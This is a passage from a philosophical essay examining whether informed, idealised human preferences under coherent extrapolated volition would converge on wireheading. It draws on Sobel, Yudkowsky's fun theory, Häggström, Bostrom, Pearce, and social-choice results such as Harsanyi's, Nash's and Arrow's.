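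Rosati thinks this difficulty makes the ideal adviser incoherent. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains that some choices determine which sensibilities a person will have. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change one's tastes much, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding whether to develop or suppress one's sympathy. Fully appreciating each life takes a particular sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

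Another solution is to make Maria forget. As Muehlhauser and Williamson describe the idea, the idealised person lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. The order of the lives then doesn't affect how she experiences each one. But in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that the whole full-information approach was "unworkable", partly because of problems with this solution. Maria must still compare the lives, and suddenly remembering a life is very unlike living it. She would remember adoring a child and also remember a bliss in which the child didn't matter, and she would have to judge both from a standpoint that belonged to neither life. Sobel also worried that the process might drive her insane.

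The writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, objects that Sobel treats the ideal judge as far too human. Gwern also reports the philosopher Anton Tupa's reply that a judge can know what a life is like without adopting its values. That may well be true of a sufficiently powerful mind, and it would solve the problem of insanity. But the judge would still need values by which to compare the two lives. If it used Maria's original values, it would be relying on someone who had never loved a child or felt anything like the wire.

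Gwern's other objection is that Sobel's argument works only against a judge who must never err. We make rough comparisons between lives all the time. One commenter easily decided that a day spent reading a good book beats a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. Muehlhauser and Williamson similarly point out that CEV isn't meant to define what is good for anyone and only has to be accurate enough to produce a good future. This is a reasonable defence of extrapolation in general, but it is less helpful for wireheading, because the two Marias disagree about something as basic as whether she should spend the rest of her life in bliss or with her daughter.

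Muehlhauser and Williamson prefer a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence would simulate many versions of Maria, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade. This seems a sensible way to treat a divided person, and the Marias might well agree on a compromise, such as bringing up the daughter first and going on the wire in old age. That would support the weak form of the convergence thesis. But the result would depend on which versions became delegates. If most of them had tried the wire first, they could outvote those who had raised the daughter. Muehlhauser and Williamson also warn that if most possible lives would drive Maria mad, choosing delegates at random could leave the decision to mad versions of her.

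### Choosing for oneself and advising someone else

Railton's adviser may recommend something that she wouldn't choose for herself. The Maria who tried the wire first might long to go back to it but still urge the original Maria to stay away, because it would spoil many other things for her. Similarly, Pearce's junkie is an informed adviser who recommends against heroin.

Other advisers might be less protective. Sobel feared that an idealised person who had become used to a far better life would think her ordinary self better off dead, much as we might view our own life after a severe brain injury. If Maria had just come off the wire, she might also judge ordinary life unfairly, because it would feel like a terrible comedown.

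Yudkowsky, in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, suggests that this fear depends on loss aversion. People typically give losses 2 to 2.5 times as much weight as equal gains, and he would have the extrapolation remove that inconsistency. Suppose Maria, knowing everything relevant, values the extra pleasure of the wire at 40 points and the life she would give up for it at 30. If losses count double, she refuses the wire beforehand, because losing her life as it is now weighs 60 against a gain of 40. Once on the wire, she stays, because losing the pleasure weighs 80 against a gain of 30. If she counts everything once, she chooses the wire, by 40 to 30. But if she had valued the pleasure at 30 and her life at 40, loss aversion would still have kept her wherever she started, and with the correction she would have chosen her life.

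Removing this bias is one of the more convincing improvements. Without it, some people would probably accept the wire, since the bias may explain some of the refusals in surveys. The bias would also make a wirehead's reluctance to come off the wire poor evidence that she was right to go on it.

In the same comment, Yudkowsky refuses to count cravings as reasons. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want that to be a reason to give him heroin. He would rather judge his possible future experiences by his current values, which include some concern for whatever new desires he comes to have. This seems right about heroin, but Maria's love for her daughter is also a new desire, which she would have only if she had the child. The extrapolation can count the love and ignore the craving only by relying on her present view that love is worth acquiring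 and addiction is not. Nearly everybody holds that view, but it is a judgment about what is valuable, and a hedonist who thought the craving led to a much better life would disagree.

It is also unclear why Maria should listen to any adviser. According to Norlin, Rosati argues that the adviser may need emotional capacities that the actual person lacks, so the two may care about different things. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. Maria might likewise dismiss advice from an imaginary self obsessed with bliss.

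Rosati also objects that these theories leave out people's ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those ideals are among a person's motives, so a theory based on her motives can include them. If he is right, we must count Maria's wish to be someone her family can rely on before we ask how much she would enjoy the wire.

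### Would different people's informed desires agree?

The convergence thesis requires Maria to reach a settled answer and other people to reach the same one. Smith argued that fully rational people would come to agree in their desires. Sobel illustrates this kind of agreement with a simple case in which everyone who was fully rational might desire only their own pleasure. Each would want the same kind of thing for herself, though they would not all want the same state of the world.

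Sobel thinks it matters how specifically we describe what people agree on. Two people might both want to listen to music, or both want to listen to the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud. People nearly always agree on something vague, since probably every rational person wants to live a good life. Agreement on a very specific kind of life, such as a lifetime of wireheading, would be much more surprising.

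He also borrows the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, so his dislike is a taste. He also opposes cruelty, and because he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be, his opposition is an ideal. Smith can allow for different tastes, because everyone could agree that people should have the ice cream they like. But he needs fully rational people to have the same ideals.

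If refusing the wire is a taste, it is a weak obstacle to the convergence thesis, since Maria would not object to a future in which she had come to like the idea. But many refusals look like ideals. The bereaved mother doesn't want to become cheerful about her son's death, and Yudkowsky doesn't want the discovery pills, however enjoyable they are. Telling them they would be glad afterwards gives them no reason to change their minds, because they already know that and it is part of what they object to. For everyone's informed desires to converge on the wire, information would have to remove ideals like these or turn them into tastes.

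Smith was optimistic because moral argument has often produced agreement, even on questions that once seemed deadlocked. Sobel replies that much of this agreement had other causes, including force, religious authority and a shared upbringing, or arose because the people who would have objected could not. He wants examples of people from radically different cultures who came to agree because of facts and logic.

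CEV requires less agreement than Smith did, because only human beings need to agree, not all possible rational agents. Humans share a reward system, which makes agreement about pleasure more likely than agreement about most things. But Smith's optimism about moral argument, even if we accept it, isn't evidence that people would agree on hedonism. Philosophers have had a long time to consider the arguments for hedonism, and most of those surveyed still leaned against the experience machine. None of them had felt perfect bliss, but their refusals suggest that more arguments would not be enough to persuade people.

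### Is there a neutral way to idealise someone?

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a case very close to wireheading. People who spend time in bliss-inducing machines regularly come to think of that time as the highest good. The machines give their brains very strong reward signals, but these are no different in kind from the signals they get from travel, good food or romantic love. You currently care more about other things, but you learn that you too would change your mind if you went in. Carlsmith asks whether the machine would distort your values or show you something you had been missing, and he doesn't think there is an obvious answer.

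Human values are a jumble of conflicting desires, habits and intuitions, and idealisation is supposed to make them coherent. On these theories, the procedure determines what Maria's values are, so requiring it not to change her values doesn't help. That requirement would work for a robot whose goal is written in one place in its program, because we could give the robot more information and check that the goal stayed the same.

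Carlsmith considers testing a method of persuasion by asking whether it would have worked whatever its content. If a fiery speaker could convince you of anything, you should distrust what he convinces you of. A wire that produced craving would do badly on this test, because stimulation can make a rat crave even a painful shock. But Carlsmith notes that people would also have become attached to a different family if they had grown up in one. A strict version of the test would therefore discard Maria's love for her daughter as well as the craving. According to Arbital, people should rely on their own standards for telling valid arguments from ones that merely change their minds, and taking a pill that alters your moral beliefs doesn't alter what is right. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether an afternoon of bliss is more like taking a pill or hearing an argument.

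Perhaps people should decide for themselves how to be idealised. Yudkowsky's formulation allows this by making people more like who they wished they were. This would count against wireheading for most people, who don't wish to become someone who cares only about bliss. Carlsmith asks why desires about one's desires should get priority over the rest. People may also be confused about what sort of person they want to be, and someone might choose a procedure that kept her permanently ignorant. Asking which procedure she would choose once idealised doesn't help much, because a procedure that turned her into a devoted wirehead would probably lead her to approve of it afterwards, as brainwashing can.

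The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks that desires determine what is good should idealise them at all. We repair a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be correct and there would be nothing to repair. Sobel answers that desires do have an independent fact to get right, namely what each option would be like. A desire based on a false picture of the wire is, in a sense, not a desire for the wire. This is the best reason for preferring one idealisation to another, and it implies fairly clearly that Maria should have equally accurate impressions of the bliss and of what she would give up. She should not have a craving for the bliss, because it would add nothing to what she could otherwise learn about what the wire is like.

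Some people idealised in this way would choose the wire, namely those who were always willing to give up their other aims for enough pleasure but had underestimated how much was available. People with a firm ideal of staying with their families, or of making real discoveries, would have no reason to change their minds. Giving people only the facts would probably change fewer minds. The idealisation that most favours wireheading, and is hardest to defend, lets people try an addictive wire and then treats whatever they want afterwards as their idealised preference.

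Sobel's answer is not fully neutral either, since it doesn't settle how Maria should choose between two conflicting things she understands perfectly and wants very much. Carlsmith thinks she would still face that choice even with complete information. He suggests that if many reasonable procedures led to similar results, we might still be right to trust them. The procedures don't agree about the wire, and Maria's answer can depend on whether she met her daughter first.

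## If every dissatisfaction is removed, is wireheading what remains?

Maria would have to try the wire before she came to prefer it. In *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström describes a route to wireheading that doesn't require anyone to try the wire or to want only pleasure. The post, a follow-up to his review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raises a worry about CEV. Human values are plainly inconsistent on the surface, and Häggström asks whether the inconsistency goes so deep that no one could remove it without giving up some of our most central values.

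As a possible example, he imagines a future in which everyone lies in bed on life support, unable to communicate, while electrodes constantly give them the most pleasurable experiences their brains allow. He thinks nearly everyone would find this absurd and unacceptable. His argument then goes as follows:

1. We reject the electrode future because it leaves us nothing to strive for, and so no meaning in our lives.
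2. We therefore want a future, F1, in which we do have something to strive for, which means that something is missing from F1.
3. F2 is exactly like F1 except that the missing thing is no longer missing. F2 must be better, or the thing wouldn't have been worth striving for.
4. If F2 still leaves something to strive for, there is an even better future, F3, and so on.
5. The series may soon arrive at the electrode future, or at something like it.

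If wireheading is what remains, our preferences are circular. We prefer F1 to the electrodes, F2 to F1, and each later future to the one before, until we find that we prefer the electrodes to F1 after all. Whatever a superintelligence offered us, we would want something else. Häggström presents this as a possible deep contradiction, not as a case for wireheading. He doesn't know how serious the problem is and accepts that there may be a way around it.

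To act on circular preferences, CEV would have to overrule at least one of them. We would get the electrodes if it overruled our wish for something to strive for, and stay in F2 if it overruled our preference for F3 over F2. The argument would show that wireheading could result from values that almost everyone holds, though it doesn't favour the electrodes over F2.

### Is each future better than the last?

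The wish to strive is only one reason to reject the electrode future. Some people who refused Nozick's machine did so because of their families. A mother whose adult son is healthy and needs nothing from her may have no ambitions left for him, but she will still want to talk to him, and the electrodes would prevent that.

Step 3 has a bigger problem, because it treats everything worth striving for as something we would like to be given. Yudkowsky's *High Challenge* (2008), part of his series on fun theory, separates goals we would be glad to have achieved for us from goals we want to achieve ourselves. Suppose you have worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years, making friends and learning new skills along the way, and an alien superintelligence offers you the cure for thirty dollars. You should buy it, because the suffering of even one patient matters more than your enjoyment of the work.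 But a runner who wants to beat real opponents by her own effort doesn't get what she wants by pressing a button marked "Win".

Suppose, for illustration, that having a cure for cancer is worth 1,000 points and the pleasure of looking for one is worth 10. A superintelligence that hands over the cure improves the world by 990 points. If a completed crossword is worth 1 point and solving it is worth 5, handing over the answers makes the world worse by 4. The crossword is still worth doing, even though you really want to know what 14 across is while you are doing it. F2 is therefore not "almost by definition" better than F1, as Häggström claims it is. A sensible superintelligence would supply the cures and leave the crosswords alone, and the series would stop there.

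He could answer that what is missing from F1 is having *solved* the crossword, not having the answers. F2 is then better, but the only way to reach it is to spend time in F1 solving the puzzle. The series then describes an ordinary life, in which someone finishes one puzzle and looks for another. The first commenter under Häggström's post similarly proposes that choosing goals, working out how to reach them, meeting unexpected obstacles, succeeding, and looking back on how one has grown may be good for us as a whole sequence. The commenter adds that a theory of the good this complicated would be harder to build into an AI safely. That is true, but the engineering difficulty doesn't show that our values are contradictory.

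A reader of *High Challenge* doubted that processes can matter apart from end states, because our memories of a process are part of the state we end up in. If that is right, a superintelligence could skip the race and give the runner a memory of winning it. She would feel exactly as if she had won. But someone who wanted to win would presumably object to this plan if she heard about it beforehand, so her desire must be about more than her final mental state.

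Step 5 is the weakest. By construction, each future keeps everything in the previous one and adds something. The electrode future removes walking, conversation, and nearly everything else people have in F1. No series of additions leads there, unless all those things were valuable only as ways of getting something we lacked. The series might lead to a world where people have their friends, their health and their gardens, and no remaining ambitions. That world isn't wireheading, though many of us would find it dull after a while, so Häggström's worry about meaning still applies.

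A better defence of the step assumes that CEV requires removing every dissatisfaction by the most direct means. Suppose the contented world lacks only a sense of purpose. A superintelligence following CEV could give people real difficulties, which would bring dissatisfaction back, or alter their brains so that they felt purposeful without having any purpose. Under that assumption it would choose the second option, and then it would be hard to see why it hadn't done the same with all the earlier dissatisfactions. But nothing in CEV implies that dissatisfaction is always bad. Someone who likes crosswords would not want to lose the feeling of being stuck if that meant losing crosswords.

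### Fun that doesn't run out

Yudkowsky discussed a version of this series almost six years before Häggström's post. He considers a prediction people sometimes make, that machines will do all the work and everyone will play computer games. He argues that games contain difficult parts, so someone will write programs to help with those, and that if the point of a game is to collect gold and experience points, the best game is the easiest one. The logical end is to stare forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN". He concludes that a long-run meaning of life requires goals that are good to pursue as well as to achieve.

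Yudkowsky's summary of the series, *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), turns this into advice for anyone imagining a utopia. They should remove drudgery to make room for better challenges, and let people do things with their own brains and bodies. Choices should have lasting consequences, because one great video game after another doesn't make a life story. Vastly superior minds should stay out of human pursuits, since most people don't like being overshadowed. Pain could remain if it is proportionate to the mistake, so that touching a hot stove gives you a blister but a moment's inattention doesn't put you in a wheelchair for life. Yudkowsky leaves the reader to work out how to satisfy all these requirements at once.

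He also says that each person's life should keep getting better. On this view F1, F2 and F3 are successive years of a good life, and the danger is that they will run out. Yudkowsky's *Continuous Improvement* (2009) estimates how long they could last. If the value of a life grows with the cube of the size of the brain living it, and people insist on a 2% improvement every year, they would need ten times the resources every 350 years and would use every atom in the observable universe after about 28,000 years. He also calculates that if the best orgasm of your life got 10% better each year, within 1,200 years it would involve enough neurotransmitter to collapse into a black hole. People content with a fixed amount of improvement each year could continue much longer, in many cosmologies until the end of the universe. The series may therefore have to end, but people would run out of resources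 while they still had plenty to strive for.

People might also need constant improvement just to stay as happy as they are. Early studies found that lottery winners were not significantly happier than average a few years, or even months, after winning. Some research on twins suggests that genes account for up to 80% of the variation in happiness. Yudkowsky usually prefers changing people's surroundings to changing their minds, but he would delete this genetic set-point "without a qualm". One of his readers thought the essay was leading up to "wireheading by another name", and another wanted to keep his low baseline because it made him create things. The charge of wireheading seems wrong because, without a set-point, people would still become happier through improvements in their lives, and would then stay happier.

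Whether fun theory avoids wireheading depends more on boredom. A creature that never got bored would have no reason to move on from its best experience. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the three most important human qualities. He means the boredom we should feel at playing one level of Super Mario Brothers for ever, even if the pixels change colour slightly each time, but not at breathing or habitually learning from evidence. Aliens without this kind of boredom might play the most exciting level of the most exciting game until the end of time, or collapse into orgasmium. He thinks we want novelty for its own sake, not because exploring is useful.

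The economist Robin Hanson asked in the comments whether this was the human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. Plenty of people are happy to succeed in the same way year after year, and when they want something new, such as a car, they may want it for status. Another reader replied that even these people's lives change more from year to year than an outsider would notice, and that they would find a truly static world unbearable. That seems right, but it may mean only that they would suffer from boredom, and a superintelligence could prevent that. *Against Against Boredom* argues for doing this eventually. Boredom leads us to care about how fast our well-being is rising, so that we even value a low point for the boost that follows. Without boredom, we could care about how high our well-being is instead. The wire would also keep us from getting bored if *Wirehead Hedonism* is right that we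 can tire of anything we enjoy, but not of pleasure itself.

Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals also helps here. Most of us would gladly never be bored in a waiting room. But most of us would refuse a change that made one level of Super Mario so fascinating that we never wanted to do anything else, even though we know we would enjoy it. If we would still refuse after reflection, CEV would keep some boredom and fun theory would avoid wireheading. However, at least one reader of *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to become orgasmium once he had met his other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

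### Purpose when every problem is solved

Fun theory is about finding better problems, while Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do if there were no problems left. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls most earlier utopias shallow because they still contain scarcity or disease and only handle them better. In a deep utopia, human effort has no practical use, even for improving oneself. Tiny robots could keep you fit while you slept, and an AI could edit a new language into your brain.

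Bostrom describes several layers of goods that would remain, which The Independent reports as "five rings of defence" against futility. The first is pleasure. The second is the texture of experience, which cognitive enhancement could enrich by letting people appreciate natural beauty or quantum physics more deeply. People could also do things for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, as climbers already do when they choose to climb Everest without needing to. The last is what Bostrom calls sociocultural entanglement, such as caring for someone you love or making her a present by hand.

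These goods differ in how much reason they give people not to wirehead. A wirehead already has pleasure, and a machine could also give her a rich texture of experience. If those were the only goods left, Bostrom's utopia would be a more varied form of wireheading.

Artificial purpose is harder to judge. A reader of *High Challenge* guessed that people with complete control over a simulated world would eventually switch to programs with built-in constraints, to have something to struggle against. That seems similar to climbing Everest. But *Complex Novelty*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, opens with a stranger case from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. A program called an exoself gives a character named Peer a new vocation at random intervals. He has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that, he was passionate about mathematics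 and proved several important new results.

Peer works hard, and because he always has something to strive for, Häggström's objection to the electrodes doesn't apply to him. But his satisfaction depends on the setting of the exoself and would be just as great if he were making chair legs, which is very close to wireheading. The climber is different if she chose Everest because she already loved mountains. An artificial purpose avoids wireheading to the extent that it comes from what a person already cares about.

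Entanglement is the best of Bostrom's defences because it directly blocks step 3 of Häggström's argument. If your sister wants a scarf that you have knitted, a superintelligence can make her a warmer one, but only you can give her what she wants, by spending some evenings knitting. The need for your effort doesn't depend on scarcity or danger. As Yudkowsky tells aspiring writers of utopias, life will never become boringly easy for their characters as long as they can make things difficult for each other.

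A superintelligence could still edit your sister so that she liked the machine's scarf just as much. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously, because human nature is malleable in his deep utopia. But she would have to want the edit, and it's hard to see why she would.

One review that Hanson quotes in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complains that the book surveys possible answers but runs out of time on page 427 without choosing one. A survey is still enough to answer Häggström, because his argument requires that *no* future be good enough. *Book Review*, a more critical post on the forum LessWrong, observes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and suggests that Bostrom worries too much about satisfying the values of the people now debating utopia. The reviewer expects his own feelings about purpose to change a great deal if he lives for millions of years. If he is right,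 step 1 may express a passing attitude. But someone who stopped needing a purpose could be content in a garden without wireheading.

### Keeping the differences and raising the level

Pearce's gradients of bliss offer another way to avoid wireheading. Häggström assumes that if something is missing, we must be dissatisfied, but Pearce would separate the lack from the dissatisfaction. Suppose a woman's moods now range from −10 to 10. Dinner with a friend puts her at 8 and a traffic jam at −3. If genetic engineers could raise all her moods by 100, dinner would put her at 108 and the traffic jam at 97. She would still prefer dinner by the same margin and still have a reason to leave home early to avoid traffic. But the traffic jam would now feel better than the happiest moment of her old life. She could strive for things without ever feeling bad about not having them yet.

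Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, argues that gradients attract people whom utilitronium doesn't appeal to because raising someone's set-point seems to preserve most of her values, memories and preferences, whereas nobody expects to survive as undifferentiated bliss. He isn't sure that this attachment to the self makes sense. People rarely complain that an orgasm lasted too long or that they lost their sense of identity during it, and he asks whether anyone would want a far better one to stop. Probably nobody would while it lasted, but people accept losing themselves briefly partly because they expect to get themselves back, just as people who enjoy sleeping still want to wake up.

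Pearce also has a practical argument, which builds on his claim that uniform bliss is incompatible with intelligence. Orgasmic bliss isn't *about* anything, so he expects natural selection to work against creatures who feel it all day. He thinks creatures living on gradients of bliss could look after themselves and the universe indefinitely. Some evidence suggests that people can be very happy without becoming indifferent. Pearce and Joy discuss Jo Cameron, a woman with an unusually high genetic set-point for happiness, and Pearce wants researchers to study people like her, who are naturally but not uniformly happy, for any hidden drawbacks.

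In a footnote, Häggström raises a difficulty for any plan of this kind. He applies his argument to God, who must allow some variation in well-being if we are to be motivated to do anything. However high the general level, we may perceive every dip as suffering and be outraged that God permits it. If so, the traffic jam would not feel like 97. Yudkowsky similarly suspects that good events may get part of their quality from comparison with worse ones. Whether this is so depends on how brains work. People like Cameron are some reason for optimism, but nobody has tested it at anything like the levels Pearce has in mind.

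Whether gradients avoid wireheading depends on how it is defined. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay that tries to make the best case for wireheading, defines wireheads as beings who have changed their reward architecture to be happy all the time. By that definition, Pearce's people are wireheads. If wireheading means pleasure without its normal causes, they are wireheads in part. When the woman has dinner with her friend, 8 of her 108 points come from the dinner and 100 from her genes. But she still has the friend, the dinner and her reasons for going. The convergence thesis is alarming because it predicts that people will lose such things, and in that respect gradients do avoid wireheading.

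A higher set-point would, however, frustrate preferences about how to feel. The bereaved mother doesn't want to feel cheerful about her son's death, but with a high enough set-point she would feel better at his funeral than she had ever felt while he was alive. Pearce indirectly admits as much. He tells Joy that a higher set-point need not change anyone's values or relationships, then calls this the "homely story" he tells conservative audiences. In practice, he expects life to change beyond our imagination as people choose ever higher settings, because he doubts anyone would rather be a hedonic billionaire than a hedonic trillionaire.

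This starts a new series, and unlike Häggström's, it heads towards maximum pleasure. It needn't reach wireheading, because each step can raise the lows along with the highs. But near the maximum, every low means less pleasure, and someone who cared only about pleasure would get rid of the lows. Pearce's practical argument wouldn't stop her if a superintelligence could look after the universe for her. She would keep the gradients only if she wanted something besides pleasure, such as to keep noticing when her friend was late.

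## What survives when many people's preferences are combined?

If most people want something besides pleasure, the convergence thesis has to rely on its second route to wireheading, the way preferences combine. Suppose a billion people have learned everything relevant and still want different things. One wants the whole world to share her faith, another wants religion to disappear, and a third wants forests to grow back over the cities. These wishes conflict, so when we add them up, much of their force cancels out. But all these people also want to feel good, and those wishes don't conflict. According to this cancellation argument, pleasure could dominate the total even if it were a modest part of what each person wanted.

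Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning to explain why people's wishes might cohere. In his example, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hated each other, so their wishes cancelled out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, and wishes like theirs add up, "coherent like the photons in a laser". He meant this as a reason for hope, but it is also a problem for the cancellation argument, because goodwill coheres at least as well as the desire for pleasure. People who love their neighbours will usually want them to have the lives they want, and those may not include wireheading.

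### A hundred people and three futures

A simple model shows when the cancellation argument works. Imagine 100 people who each care about their own pleasure and about their own other wishes. Both run from 0, for none at all, to 1, for as much as possible. A person's utility, which measures how well a future suits her, is

w × pleasure + (1 − w) × other wishes

where w is the weight she gives to pleasure. Suppose w is 0.3 for everyone, so pleasure matters less than half as much as everything else put together.

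| Future | Pleasure | Other wishes | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal wireheading | 1 for everyone | 0 for everyone | 30 |
| One person's vision imposed on all | 0.5 for everyone | 1 for that person, 0 for the other 99 | 15.7 |
| A divided world | 0.7 for everyone | 0.8 for everyone | 77 |

Wireheading's total score is nearly twice that of the imposed vision. Even if w were only 0.02, wireheading would score slightly higher, because it gives everyone a little of what they want, while the vision satisfies the wishes of one person in a hundred. If these were the only two futures, the cancellation argument would be correct.

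In the divided world, however, people with different aims live in different places or under different rules, and most of them get most of what they want. Wireheading scores higher than this future only if w is more than about 0.73, so people would have to care over two and a half times as much about pleasure as about everything else combined. The scores for the divided world are guesses, but they could be very inaccurate without changing the result. With w at 0.3, the divided world would still score higher if it satisfied only 13% of people's other wishes. If genetic engineers raised everyone's set-point as Pearce proposes, so that pleasure in the divided world reached 0.95, wireheading would score higher only if w were above 0.94.

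The table also assumes that wireheads merely fail to get the other things they want. But many people object to being wireheaded. If we represent this by scoring their other wishes at −0.5, the total for universal wireheading falls to −5, below even the total for the imposed vision. A score of −0.5 is appropriate only for objections that would survive idealisation.

Everyone wants pleasure in all of these comparisons, so this shared desire can't explain why wireheading wins some and loses others. The result depends on whether one option can satisfy most people's other wishes at the same time. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives a reason to expect such an option: the universe is big, and people's non-moral preferences tend to be about how their own lives go. People who disagree about how to live can usually live differently. The woman who wants the whole world to share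 her faith would get much less from a divided world, as would someone who can't bear anybody being wireheaded. But such people also want things for themselves and their families, so few of them seem likely to score below 0.13.

### Wishes without limit

A divided world is much less attractive to people whose wishes have no limit. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else cares about, or with a shared good that everyone values a little, such as hedonium or civilisations of happy, flourishing people. Each person values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as the shared good, and twice as much of either is always twice as good.

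Left to themselves, the million people would each fill one galaxy with simulations. If they agree to make the shared good instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much per galaxy, which she considers a thousand times better than her one galaxy of simulations. So if the shared good is hedonium, they would all choose to fill the million galaxies with it, even though each of them hardly cares about it.

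This is a much better version of the cancellation argument, because the people could divide the galaxies but prefer not to. Here, a millionth of the galaxies satisfies only a millionth of someone's other wishes, whereas in the earlier model a hundredth of the world satisfied 80% of them. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives the general condition for such a deal. If people value the shared good at a fraction m of their private good, at least 1/m people must take part for the deal to be worth making. With billions of people, it could be worth making even if m is extremely small.

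A more detailed example from Forethought adds ordinary goods such as food and shelter, which people value less the more they have. Ten billion people each own $10,000 and value simulations of themselves five billion times as much as the shared good. Without coordination, each person spends $400 on ordinary goods and $9,600 on simulations. With coordination, each spends $100 on ordinary goods and $9,900 on the shared good.

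Nobody in this example becomes a wirehead. People devote a small share of their resources to their own lives and the rest to distant matter, so the argument supports, at most, hedonium in the parts of the universe that no one needs for anything else. It also requires people to want pleasure to exist no matter who feels it, which doesn't follow from wanting pleasure for themselves. Many people want strangers to be happy, but they may be thinking of strangers with friends and jobs, in which case they would prefer the flourishing civilisations to hedonium.

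Even people who all valued hedonium might not agree to make it. Forethought notes that people today seem to spend a fairly fixed share of their money on good causes, and rarely give more when they learn that a charity can do far more with each dollar. If that continued, they wouldn't spend more on hedonium even if a deal made it effectively cheaper. Each person would also prefer that everyone else switch to hedonium while she kept making simulations. A contract that required everyone to sign would fail if one person refused, and a contract that required only 90% would tempt each person to leave it to the others. Someone might even alter her own mind to stop caring about hedonium and so avoid paying for it. Forethought tentatively concludes that a government with the power to tax would do better than voluntary contracts. A superintelligence carrying out CEV could play the same role, so this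 problem is less serious for CEV than for people bargaining among themselves.

Some people would also do better in smaller groups. A nationalist who values her nation's good a hundred times as much as the shared good would rather make a deal with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. If there are ten nations of equal size, people will prefer the national deal only if they value national glory more than ten times as much as hedonium. Forethought concludes that twenty people, two from each of ten nations, would pair off by nation if they valued national glory at 0.8 and hedonium at 0.11. But these figures favour hedonium, which scores 2.2 with all twenty people (20 × 0.11), while national glory scores 1.6 with two (2 × 0.8).

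### Sums, products and votes

The totals for the hundred people are sums of their utilities. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in this way. In 1955 he proved that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities if its preferences and each person's preferences between risky options are consistent in a certain sense, and if society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

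The weights matter because utilities have no natural unit. If we multiply all of one person's scores by 200, they still describe the same preferences but count 200 times as much in the total. Suppose 99 people have a w of 0.3 and one man cares only about pleasure. The divided world wins easily if everyone counts equally, but if we multiply his scores by 200, universal wireheading wins by about 230 to 216.

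To justify any weights, we have to compare how much different people gain or lose. Pearce's brain scans might let us do this for pleasure, but we would still need to know how much pleasure is worth as much to each person as seeing the forests return. If we counted only what we could compare with confidence, we would leave out the forests and bias the result towards wireheading.

Nash bargaining avoids this problem. For each option, we work out how much each person would gain compared with having no agreement. We then multiply these gains and choose the option with the largest product. Multiplying one person's scores by 200 multiplies every product by 200, so it doesn't affect the choice. The method also rules out any option that leaves someone worse off than she would be without an agreement.

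These rules all give the same result if everyone has a w of 0.3, because all hundred people then prefer the divided world to the wire. But suppose 60 people have a w of 0.8 and 40 have a w of 0.3, and that life without an agreement is worth 0.4 to each of them. The 60 get 0.8 from universal wireheading and 0.72 from the divided world. The 40 get 0.3 and 0.77. Adding up the utilities favours the divided world by 74 to 60, and Nash bargaining rules out universal wireheading because it would leave 40 people worse off than having no agreement. A majority vote between the two would put everyone on the wire, because 60 people slightly prefer it.

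Adding another option changes the result again. If the 60 go on the wire and the 40 live in the divided world, everyone gets their favourite and the total rises to 78.8. No one has a reason to vote against this unless they mind what the others do, as some of the 40 would if their husbands or children were among the 60. This outcome matches the weak form of the convergence thesis.

Majority voting can also choose wireheading when nobody ranks it first. Suppose each of the hundred people has a different vision for the whole world, ranks universal wireheading second, and ranks the other 99 visions below it. Wireheading gets no votes if everyone votes for their favourite, but it wins by 99 to 1 in a separate vote against each vision. This is the cancellation argument again, and it fails in the same way if a divided world is available and everyone prefers it.

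Majority votes between pairs of options can even form a cycle. Suppose Ann ranks wireheading first, then a world of gardens, then a world of monasteries. Ben ranks them gardens, monasteries, wireheading, and Cara ranks them monasteries, wireheading, gardens. Two of the three prefer wireheading to gardens, two prefer gardens to monasteries, and two prefer monasteries to wireheading. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore get any of the three results.

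In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are at least three options, no rule based only on people's rankings can always give a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options using only how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator.

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, because it depends on our being unable to compare different people's preferences and on the need to discourage people from misreporting them. Misreporting is the subject of a related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, and it would hardly matter to a superintelligence that could read preferences directly from people's brains. If the superintelligence could also compare how strongly people wanted things, Arrow's theorem would no longer apply, but making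 those comparisons would mean finding the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. Eckersley notes a similar problem for a "parliament" of ethical theories, which still needs an exchange rate between the things that different theories value. He recommends that AI systems treat some comparisons as uncertain. An AI that couldn't tell which of two options was better might do nothing, look for a clearly better option, or ask people to decide.

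### How CEV handles disagreement

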